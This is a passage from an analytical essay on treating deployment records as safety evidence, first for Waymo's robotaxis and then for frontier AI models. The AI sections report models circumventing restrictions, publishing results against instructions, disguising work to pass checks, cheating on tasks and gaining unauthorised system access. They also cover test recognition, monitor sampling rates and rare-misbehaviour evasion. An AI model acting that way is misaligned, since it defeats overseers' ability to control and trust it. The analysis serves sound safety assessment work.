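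They published the method in a peer-reviewed journal, with results for 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* summarised the results: Waymo had 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries than human drivers, 96 per cent fewer intersection crashes and 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes. Waymo's figures to June 2026 use the same method and look similar. The table covers crashes that injured anyone.

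| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions, which even a careful driver cannot always prevent when the car behind fails to stop. The published rates imply about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, against 58 expected at the human rate. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even with so few crashes, because at the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence range Waymo's rate would still be about 85 per cent below the human one.

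### Objections to the comparison

Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The local benchmark partly addresses this objection by comparing Waymo with people driving in the same areas. It does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. The cities in the comparison also get little or no snow, so the record provides little evidence about winter driving elsewhere.

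The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. Waymo says it uses this benchmark because it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a 25-million-mile study with the insurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims than the newest human-driven cars. A safer vehicle body therefore probably explains only a small part of the difference.

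Crash reporting also differs. Waymo must report even minor contact, while about 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police. The researchers raise the human injury rate to allow for this. Without that adjustment, the 82 per cent reduction would be about 74 per cent. They do not adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably favour the human drivers.

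The researchers made other choices that may favour Waymo. They exclude crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, even if its behaviour might have contributed. They also class a crash as serious only when they have obtained the police report, so late reports could raise the count. An empty Waymo has no occupants to injure, but this can't explain much of the result, because airbag deployments also fell by 82 per cent.

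Company authorship is a reason for caution, and Swiss Re's study isn't fully independent either, because Swiss Re worked with Waymo. But Waymo publishes its mileage and crash identifiers, which outsiders can check against the federal reports. The objections leave the size of the reduction in injuries open to argument, but there probably is a reduction.

### What the record can say about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over the same distance. The large reduction in serious crashes is encouraging, but deaths may not fall by the same proportion. For example, the serious-crash comparison leaves out freeway crashes, which happen at higher speeds.

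Waymo has also tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 per cent of them when it replaced the other driver. These results support the expectation of fewer deaths, but the reconstructions cannot reveal new kinds of crashes that the software might cause.

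A death also greatly increases the distance that conservative Bayesian inference requires. Zhao and colleagues calculated a requirement of 69 million miles, assuming no deaths and an assessor who was already 90 per cent sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers. After one death, their formula requires about 1.6 billion miles to support the same claim.

The increase is so large because, under the worst prior, cars that meet their designers' goal are now almost perfect, with one death per 10¹⁵ miles. Such cars would almost never be involved in a death, so a single death is strong evidence that they have missed the goal. This inference is too harsh for public roads, where other drivers can hit even a perfect car. If the assessor can rule out rates below the designers' goal, the required distance falls to about 500 million miles.

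### What an update does to the old record

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software. The company pools them because splitting the record by version would leave too few miles for each. The pooled record is a reasonable measure of what the service has achieved so far, but it is weak evidence about the latest release.

If an update doubled every crash rate, the fleet, at 4 million miles a week, would have about five injury crashes a week instead of about three, and engineers could probably detect the change within a couple of months. Serious crashes would rise from about one every 22 weeks to one every 11, so a change that affected only serious crashes could go undetected for much longer.

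Extrapolating from past improvement doesn't solve this. Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to data from Waymo's testing, in which human drivers took over from the software 528 times in 51 months. The better models predicted a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next takeover. The researchers consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but not for judging safety, because the latest update may have broken the trend and the models would not reflect the change until the next failure.

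Engineers can still use the old record if they have good reason to think that the new version is at least as safe. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* does this by assigning probabilities to the old and new failure rates together. As a simplified example, suppose the old version's record makes an assessor 99 per cent sure that its failure rate was below some limit, and tests of both versions make her 90 per cent sure that the new one is no worse. At worst, the 1 per cent and 10 per cent doubts never overlap, so she can be at least 89 per cent sure that the new version's failure rate is also below the limit.

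Most of the remaining doubt concerns the update. Another hundred million miles by the old version could remove at most one percentage point of that doubt, so she would learn more from better comparison tests or from miles driven by the new version. She must also judge the 90 per cent figure after seeing the old version's record, because an excellent record makes the old version harder to match.

A separate, simpler safety monitor that stays the same when engineers retrain the driving software is one reason to expect little change, but retraining can change the mistakes the monitor has to catch. So can moving an unchanged car to a new environment. In the summer of 2026 Waymo was preparing to drive without human specialists in four more cities, planning freeway tests in Dallas and adapting its software to a new Hyundai model. Its published comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan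 areas.

### When the log omits the kind of failure

Salako and Muhammad warned about logs that do not separate a safety monitor's needless braking from its failures to brake, and they calculated how much the missing detail matters.

If the monitor makes no mistakes, it makes no difference whether the assessor can tell one kind of mistake from another. In one example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. An assessor who knows which kind of mistake it was needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to regain the earlier level of confidence, while one who doesn't know needs only about a thousandth as many.

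The informed assessor needs more evidence than the less informed one because they can consider the possibility that a good monitor almost never makes this particular mistake, in which case the mistake suggests that the monitor is bad. A calculation that lumps the two kinds together leaves out this possibility. To address this, Salako and Muhammad calculate the result for every combination of failures that fits the log and use the least favourable one. Their figures are illustrative and do not translate directly into crashes per mile.

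Recording what kind of failure occurred can be difficult. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, analysts can't tell from the outcome whether braking was necessary, so they have to simulate what the car would have done otherwise.

The data must also match the use the claim covers. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to periods without significant changes in software or surroundings. They also show that if successive outcomes may be related, confidence first rises with failure-free operation but eventually falls, because a very long run without failures may only mean that conditions stayed easy.

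### The school-bus fault

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta drove around such a bus. A local television station broadcast video of a Waymo passing a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October (Michigan Public, 2025). According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*, the Atlanta incident prompted Austin's school district to check its own bus cameras, and the district found that Waymos had been passing its buses since August.

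Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the cars would slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on. Waymo assured the district in a letter on 5 November that it had updated the software, but the district recorded five more violations after that, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. On 24 November an NHTSA official asked the company whether it had developed a suitable repair and whether it would stop operating at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. The official's email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), cited 19 documented incidents.

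By then Waymo had installed another update, on 17 November, and said it believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. In December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. An ordinary recall can take months or years while owners bring in their cars, but this one formally recorded a software change that Waymo had already sent to every affected car.

The violations continued. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The NTSB reports in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers. According to Education Week (2026), the district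 had documented 23 incidents by the time the NTSB opened an investigation later that month.

Changing the driving software might not be enough to prevent a repeat of the January incident. The software had detected that the car might need to wait, but it relied on a human assistant, who gave the wrong answer. Waymo would also have to change how assistants make this decision, or stop letting them override the car.

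In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the repair. The repair therefore did not eliminate the problem, but it may have reduced it, because the period after the repair was much longer than the part of the school year before it. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March. A later change may have worked, but citations also depend on whether someone records and reports a violation.

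Waymo's crash statistics could not have revealed this fault. The recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so Waymo's injury record could have stayed excellent while its cars repeatedly drove past children boarding buses. The warning came from outsiders with cameras. Because the cars shared software, one incident in Atlanta was a good reason to look for the same behaviour in Austin.

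### Why a single crash does limited harm

A car carries a few people, and a crash on a city street usually involves a handful of others at most. A fault shared by 3,000 cars could harm many more, but each car usually encounters the triggering situation separately. Engineers may therefore have time to investigate the first crash and restrict or stop the rest of the fleet. A stopped car can still be a hazard, but it is far easier to make safe than an aircraft in flight.

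This protection is weaker when one event affects many cars together. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many Waymos stopped in the road while waiting for remote staff to confirm what to do. The main effect was blocked traffic. A faulty update that made cars accelerate would be much more dangerous, which is a strong reason to install updates on a few cars first.

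A crash may end a company's service even if society can tolerate the harm. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a Waymo competitor. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

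## How AI developers use deployment as evidence

Waymo can use an old version's record to support a new version only if it has good reason to think the new one is at least as safe. Developers of frontier AI face the same problem with every new model. OpenAI and Anthropic test their models before release, but they also treat what happens in use as evidence of safety. OpenAI uses failures in limited deployment to find out what its tests missed. Anthropic also argues that because people have used its earlier models widely without finding signs of dangerous goals, a similar new model probably has none.

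### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues for iterative deployment. Test conditions never perfectly match real use, so no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. OpenAI recommends starting with limited access, monitoring the model closely and keeping the ability to pause or withdraw it.

OpenAI's example is a general-purpose model built to work unsupervised for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction. During limited use inside the company, this one often kept looking for a way around it, and sometimes found one. In one case it published results outside the company, though its user had told it to share them only internally. OpenAI quickly withdrew them, but other people had already used them. In another case the model disguised part of its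 work to get past an automated check.

OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. Many safety controls check one action at a time, and each of the model's steps could look acceptable even when the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to remember them. It added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it until the user has looked at it. OpenAI then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported on 20 July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention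 in the several weeks since.

This is fly-fix-fly with a small group of users, and it shows most of the repair loop. Training the model to remember instructions addresses a cause of the failures, while the monitor limits the harm from causes nobody has found. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker, because the recreated situations cover only failures OpenAI already knew about, and the company notes that the model may not repeat an action even in the same situation. OpenAI also reports that doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, which would suggest that the repairs helped in situations other than the original incidents, but it gives no figures.

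OpenAI also does not give the number of tasks the model completed after access resumed. If it completed 1,000 without a serious circumvention, the 3/n rule puts the rate below about one in 330 tasks. If it completed 50, the bound is only about one in 17. Both bounds hold only if someone would have noticed a failure. The case of the automated check was easy to notice because the model's comments to the user and its written reasoning openly described what it was doing.

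The episode is good evidence that limited deployment can correct a prior safety demonstration, but poor evidence that it can replace one. OpenAI calls testing before deployment essential, and it had to rely on tests that missed the problem when it decided to begin internal use. Limiting access kept the consequences small, but could not show in advance that they would be.

### Anthropic's argument from earlier models

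Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assessed the risk that its most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, would sabotage an organisation that used it, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic was mainly concerned with coherent misaligned goals, meaning dangerous goals that a model would pursue consistently across many situations and try to hide.

Part of the case that Opus 4.6 has no such goal rests on experience with earlier models:

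1. People have used earlier models widely, including for relatively high-stakes work. These models include Opus 4.5, the immediate predecessor.
2. If any of them had been pursuing a coherent misaligned goal, warning signs would probably have appeared.
3. Anthropic has seen none.
4. Its usual training process therefore tends to produce models without such goals.
5. Opus 4.6 is similar to Opus 4.5 in training and capability. A dramatic change in its goals is unlikely, and Anthropic would probably have caught a smaller one.

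The second step determines how much the clean record is worth. Suppose an assessor initially gives Opus 4.5 a 10 per cent chance of having a dangerous goal, and thinks that wide use would reveal such a goal 80 per cent of the time. If no signs appear, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.02, or 2 per cent.

If the chance that a model has a hidden goal starts at 10 per cent, and wide use would reveal such a goal only 20 per cent of the time, then wide use that reveals nothing lowers the chance only to about 8 per cent. If the model would never act on its goal while people could catch it, the chance stays at 10 per cent, however many people use the model.

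Anthropic acknowledges that a model might decide it must avoid being caught, and then do nothing, or only things that would go unnoticed for many months. The company writes that, in that case, a lack of concerning behaviour would not be sufficient evidence that the model is safe. It considers this scenario very unlikely in current models because it expects that intermediate failures would have appeared first. That is plausible if models become better at concealment gradually, since clumsy attempts should then come before skilful ones, but a sudden improvement could remove this warning.

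Anthropic also states that it cannot use the argument to show that all its future models will be safe. The argument requires a predecessor that was trained similarly and is not dramatically less capable, and that people have watched closely without finding significant warning signs. Even when two models are very similar, someone could change the second one's goals by tampering with its training data.

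Anthropic also relies on evidence other than operating experience. It argues that its training gives models little incentive to seek power, and that its tests of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of a coherent misaligned goal. Its researchers have tried to create misaligned models. In one project, they used heavy-handed training to instil a hidden goal, then needed further intensive training to stop the model from readily confessing it. Anthropic takes this as some evidence that such goals are unlikely to arise from small changes to its normal training process, although most of these experiments used less capable models.

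### METR's review

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a companion document in which Anthropic made the same case. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, completed in March 2026, agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6's misaligned actions leading to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not been using the model for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations".

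This evidence concerns Opus 4.6 itself, so it does not depend on the model resembling Opus 4.5. But it became available only after Anthropic had released the model, so it could not inform that decision. A few weeks of use also reveal frequent or conspicuous misbehaviour much more readily than they reveal a goal that the model would pursue patiently.

METR was less convinced by the comparison with Opus 4.5. Private information from Anthropic and METR's own very uncertain measurements led it to conclude that the two models differed too much in scale and training for the older one's behaviour to provide strong assurance about the newer one. It wanted empirical support for the comparison, such as earlier experiments in which similar changes had little effect on a model's behaviour. METR classed this as a minor issue because it was very unlikely to change the overall conclusion.

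Some of METR's results suggest that behaviour had changed. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found five runs in which Opus 4.5 cheated and 19 in which Opus 4.6 did. The comparison is rough because METR did not look for cheating in exactly the same way for both models. Cheating on a test is very different from sabotage, but METR thought it might indicate other problems that Anthropic's tests had not caught. METR was also concerned that Opus 4.6 could recognise artificial test scenarios and behave differently in them.

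METR recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from 10 per cent to nearly all use. If a monitor reads a random tenth of sessions and recognises all the misbehaviour in them, a model that misbehaves in five sessions still has a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of escaping notice. The model would have to misbehave in 29 sessions before that chance fell below 5 per cent.

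The record was less complete than either organisation realised. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems during a test in January, and that the company identified the incident only in August. The incident happened before the public release, so it does not contradict METR's statement about public use, but it does make the absence of known incidents weaker evidence.

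### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) rated the risk from its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic had used nearly the same rating since its first assessment of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which found the risk very low but not fully negligible.

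In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but chose "low" as a precaution because its uncertainty had grown. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still includes experience with prior models among its reasons for thinking severe, widespread misalignment is unlikely.

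The incidents therefore changed the conclusion but not most of the argument. They bear most directly on the assumption that people would notice warning signs. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic noticed its own incidents only when it searched old records, a search prompted by events at OpenAI that had led to an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face. He accepts that Anthropic would probably know if severe misalignment were widespread in its models, but he is inclined to call the overall risk "medium".

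The size of this change is hard to judge because the ratings have no strict numerical definitions, so nobody can check them against a numerical target like the one in Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case. Still, lowering confidence after unexpected failures is the right response for a developer that counts operating experience as evidence. A developer that let good experience support its case but never let bad experience weaken it would be using the record only for reassurance.

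### Comparison with a formal argument

Feakins and colleagues criticize AI developers for borrowing the safety case from engineering but typically arguing only that they looked for problems and found none. Anthropic goes further in its case by giving reasons, based on training, to expect safety and by stating when its conclusion would stop applying to later models. METR wanted to restore one such condition from the 2025 pilot, which was that no other major AI developer uses Claude on a large scale, because another company's safeguards might be less thorough. An engineer making a proven-in-use argument must likewise check that the operating profile has not changed.

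The argument from earlier models is more vulnerable to the complaint. It also relies on looking for problems and finding none, though over a much longer period and with many more users. The following table compares it with the formal arguments engineers use when a new version of a system replaces an old one.

| What the argument needs | Formal argument | Anthropic's argument |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of failure | An event specified in advance, such as an injury crash | A warning sign of a coherent misaligned goal |
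| The old system's exposure | A count of miles, hours or demands | Wide use, some of it high-stakes |
| The chance of noticing a failure | An estimate, or an assumption that observers miss nothing | A judgement that signs would probably have appeared |
| The new system's similarity | A probability that it is no worse, based on tests of both | A judgement based on training and capabilities |
| A conclusion | A bound on the failure rate at a stated confidence | A verbal rating |

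Some of these gaps are hard to avoid. Nobody has seen a model carry out a catastrophic plan, so there is no failure rate to estimate, and an invented number would be no better than a judgement in words. But Anthropic could define failure more precisely. METR noted that the company never indicated what kind or frequency of misaligned behaviour would count as evidence of a dangerous goal. Without a threshold set in advance, it is too easy to dismiss each new oddity as harmless.

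The chance of noticing a failure is easier to measure, and by August Anthropic was testing how many cases of misbehaviour its monitors caught. According to Mowshowitz's summary, a second stage of filtering cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine alarms. Figures like these could replace part of the judgement in the second step of the argument, at least for the kinds of misbehaviour tested.

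The similarity of the two models is likely to be the largest source of doubt, and, as with Waymo's updates, further use of the old version does little to remove it. An assessor might instead look at how often new models have turned out worse than their predecessors. If she starts with no opinion and the developer has replaced its model ten times without introducing a dangerous goal, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8 per cent, that the next replacement will introduce one. She would also have to be sure that all ten replacements had been safe, which is partly what the argument is meant to establish.

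Outsiders have had little chance to check these judgements. Waymo publishes its mileage and crash identifiers, but the evidence about how two AI models differ is mostly confidential. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's March review, and the only passage METR had to reword concerned the changes in scale and training between Opus 4.5 and 4.6. METR says none of its main conclusions depended on the missing detail. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could assess the company's reasoning but not independently examine the deployment records behind it. They expect different terms for future reviews.

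A predecessor's record is least useful after a large jump in capability, when a developer most wants reassurance. Mythos Preview was such a jump from Opus 4.6. Anthropic had no earlier model of equal capability to learn from, although Mythos Preview's successors could draw on experience with it. A developer in that position can still start with limited use. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic did this with an unreleased system called Model 2, a smaller jump than Mythos Preview, by first using it internally, where Anthropic had better controls. The review before that first use was much shorter than usual, and most or all of its evidence came from earlier versions of the model saved during training.

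## What counts as independent operating exposure for an AI model

Anthropic's argument from earlier models depends on how widely people have used them, but it doesn't quantify that use. A popular model handles billions of requests, all answered by the same weights. Whether that matters depends on what someone wants to learn from the record. If each request counts as an independent trial, then by the 3/n rule a billion requests without an incident would put the incident rate below three in a billion, which looks close to the standard for airliners.

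### Choosing the unit

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model misstates a shop's refund policy. The conversations can all run on the same weights because the developer is estimating the error rate of that one model, just as someone can estimate a coin's bias by tossing it repeatedly. Conversations can serve as exposures here if they reflect the ordinary mix of customers and questions.

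A rare input that triggers serious harm is hard to rule out from an operating record, because the variety of inputs matters more than the number of conversations. If a million customers ask the same ten questions, the record covers little more than ten inputs. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) considers a case in which one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A million test prompts would probably include no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in use would include about a hundred.

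Training may also leave a model with a hidden disposition, such as a goal that it pursues only when the stakes are high. Either every copy of the model has the disposition or none does. Conversations are evidence about the disposition only if it would show in them, and the ten-millionth conversation adds little evidence beyond the first million. To learn how often a training process produces such dispositions, a developer has to count training runs, because all conversations with one model reflect the same run.

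There are few training runs to count. In February 2026 Anthropic listed 19 Claude models, going back to the first. Even if all 19 came from independent runs and were known to be free of hidden goals, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance that the next run produces a model with a hidden goal would be about 15 per cent. The runs are also not independent. Early in its training, Claude Opus 4.6 learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had themselves learned from still earlier ones, so a flaw could pass from one model to the next.

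| Unit | What it can help to measure | Why the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Token (a word or part of one) | Very little about safety | Each token depends on those before it |
| Conversation | How often known errors occur in ordinary chat | Many conversations repeat the same request |
| Task | Failures of agents that act over many steps | Tasks differ greatly in length and in what they allow the model to do |
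| User | Whether failures affect many people or a few | One user may run thousands of similar jobs |
| Application | Whether failures depend on particular instructions or tools | A few large applications may supply most of the traffic |
| Model version | Whether updates introduce faults | Versions share data and methods, and sometimes weights |
| Developer | Whether a company's practices prevent failures | There are few developers, and they borrow methods from each other |

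Choosing too small a unit of exposure inflates the operating record. An agent may take hundreds of actions in one task, and the behavior of OpenAI's long-running model showed that each action can look acceptable when the whole sequence is not. Counting actions would then give hundreds of successes for one failed task. For a car's safety monitor, Salako and Muhammad avoid this mistake by counting each decision whether to intervene as one exposure, instead of counting each camera reading used to make it.

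### Correcting for clusters

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in groups. Pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other, so a thousand pupils from ten schools provide less information about a country than a thousand from a thousand schools. Conversations also come in groups, because those in the same application share instructions, tools and a type of customer.

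If each cluster contains m conversations, and r is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)r.

Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the number of independent conversations that would carry about as much information. For example, one million conversations from 100 applications, with 10,000 in each and a correlation of only 0.01 within each application, have a design effect of 1 + 9,999 × 0.01, or about 101. They are equivalent to about 9,900 independent conversations. If none of them failed, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000 instead of 3 in a million.

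More traffic from the same applications adds little independent exposure. Doubling the conversations in each application raises the equivalent number of independent conversations only from about 9,900 to 9,950, while doubling the number of applications doubles it.

The design effect describes the uncertainty in an average, so it is only an approximation for events so rare that the record contains none. The exact bound depends on how failures are spread across applications. If they occur only in certain applications, each of which fails in 1 per cent of its conversations, 3 in 10,000 is about right. After a hundred applications with no failures, up to about 3 per cent of all applications could still be of this kind, and 3 per cent of 1 per cent is 3 in 10,000. If failure rates instead vary smoothly between applications, following a beta distribution with the same correlation, the bound is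 about 7 in 100,000.

The developer also cannot estimate r from a clean record. It has to estimate r from more common failures and hope that rare ones cluster in the same way.

### When the correlation itself is in doubt

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows what an assessor can claim when they only suspect that outcomes are related. Its model has two unknowns, the overall chance of failure, x, and the chance that a failure is followed by another, λ. Outcomes are independent if λ equals x, and failures come in bursts if λ is larger. If λ is 1, the system either fails every time or never fails, so its chance of a failure-free record is 1 − x, however long the record is.

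That extreme case explains why confidence can eventually fall as a clean record grows, as it can for a car's safety monitor. Salako and Zhao work this out in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). A good system that fails independently once in 100,000 uses has a 90 per cent chance of completing 10,000 uses without failure, a 37 per cent chance of completing 100,000, and almost no chance of completing a million. An all-or-nothing system with a one in ten chance of always failing has a 90 per cent chance of a clean record at all three lengths, so the all-or-nothing explanation fits better as the clean record grows.

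Even slight doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the conclusions drawn from them. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system passes 100,000 tests. An assessor who assumes independence can be 99 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 4.7 in 100,000. An assessor who allows a 0.35 per cent probability of positive correlation can be 99 per cent confident only that it is below one in ten, a bound about 2,000 times as high. This is a worst case, since the example uses conservative Bayesian inference.

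Confidence does not fall in this way if the system might contain no faults, because a fault-free system would also never fail. Freedom from faults may be plausible for a simple reactor protection system but not for a language model. A few failures can also help, since a mix of failures and successes rules out a system that always does one or the other. But if the assessor's initial suspicion of correlation is too strong, no amount of testing restores confidence.

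The all-or-nothing case is more realistic than it sounds. Salako and Zhao note that a system may show no failures because its inputs were easy or because whatever checks the results cannot recognise a failure. An AI developer could reduce both doubts by looking for milder failures of the same kind. A record without large unauthorised actions is more believable if monitors regularly catch small ones than if they have never caught anything.

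In February 2026 Anthropic's automated supervisor for its programming tool caught 91 per cent of 187 synthetic attacks. But that test did not cover the second stage of filtering, which removed common false alarms.

### When the use changes

An AI model's operating profile depends on its instructions, tools, permissions and users. For example, a record of answering a million questions about databases doesn't include how the model acts when it has permission to delete a database.

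Ordinary use changes too, even when the model stays the same. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. For a typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it did between that model and the next. Some of this variation may come from changes to OpenAI's instructions to its models, which the researchers could not separate out. The data also left out business customers, programming tools and conversations with attached files, so even a record this large covers only part of what people do with the models.

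The same model can have different operating records when it is deployed with different safeguards. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes two products that use the same model, with classifiers (automatic filters) added to Fable. A clean record for Fable is evidence about the model and its filters together. It is much weaker evidence about Mythos, because the absence of incidents doesn't show how many the filters prevented.

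Some users search for failures deliberately. If an attack works once in 10,000 attempts, someone who automates 30,000 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and can then share the method with others. One discovery may therefore lead to thousands of related failures after a long period without any. A million ordinary conversations provide little evidence about this risk. A better measure is how much effort skilled attackers have put into breaking the same version with the same safeguards.

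Instances can also influence each other, and agents that developers meant to keep isolated have coordinated. When this happens, their tasks no longer count as independent exposures, even if the tasks come from different users.

### When the model recognises a test

Tests show how a model behaves in real use only if it behaves the same way in both settings. Suppose a model recognises 98.9 per cent of tests and never misbehaves in a test that it recognises. If it completes 10,000 tests without misbehaving, only the 110 it didn't recognise are evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour there rises from 3 in 10,000 to nearly 3 in 100. If it recognises every test, none of them provide such evidence, however many are run.

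Current models come close to those recognition rates. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The model also reasoned, without being prompted, about how it was being overseen in 62 to 76 per cent of cases in alignment tests, compared with 0.12 per cent in real use.

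The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that all 20 models studied became less willing to start a war when the prompt mentioned an alignment test, which is a much stronger cue than most tests contain. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, in which suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased its misbehaviour. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high recognition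 rate is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how far the results are wrong.

Test results can overstate or understate how well a model behaves in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

Some evaluators have already lost confidence in particular test results. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested. Anthropic said it withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust them to represent behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

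Reading what a model writes is not enough to detect test awareness, so researchers can also look for signs of it in the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports such signs in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Of individual turns, 6.5 per cent showed only internal signs, 1.1 per cent contained an explicit mention, and 9.4 per cent were unclear.

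Developers can make tests more realistic, or suppress a model's internal signals that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did both for Opus 4.6, running most of its important tests with and without suppression. It also compared how earlier models behaved in tests and after release, and saw no major change. If those models had been behaving well only for the tests, they should have behaved noticeably worse after release. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7's habit of writing code that passed a programmer's tests without solving the problem had already appeared before release. This comparison is useful evidence against crude deception, but not against a model that consistently evades detection.

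A model could also escape notice by misbehaving very rarely. If it misbehaved once in a million uses, it would have a 99 per cent chance of passing 10,000 tests, but would misbehave about a thousand times in a billion uses. Anthropic tried to measure whether Opus 4.6 could plan such a strategy, but it had no confidence in the results because the test did not draw out the model's full ability.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see in tests

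A count of failures doesn't show how close each success came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) recovers some of this information. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so every query has its own probability of producing a harmful answer, even if no harmful answer has appeared yet. The paper estimates this probability for each test query and examines how quickly the highest values rise as the sample of queries grows.

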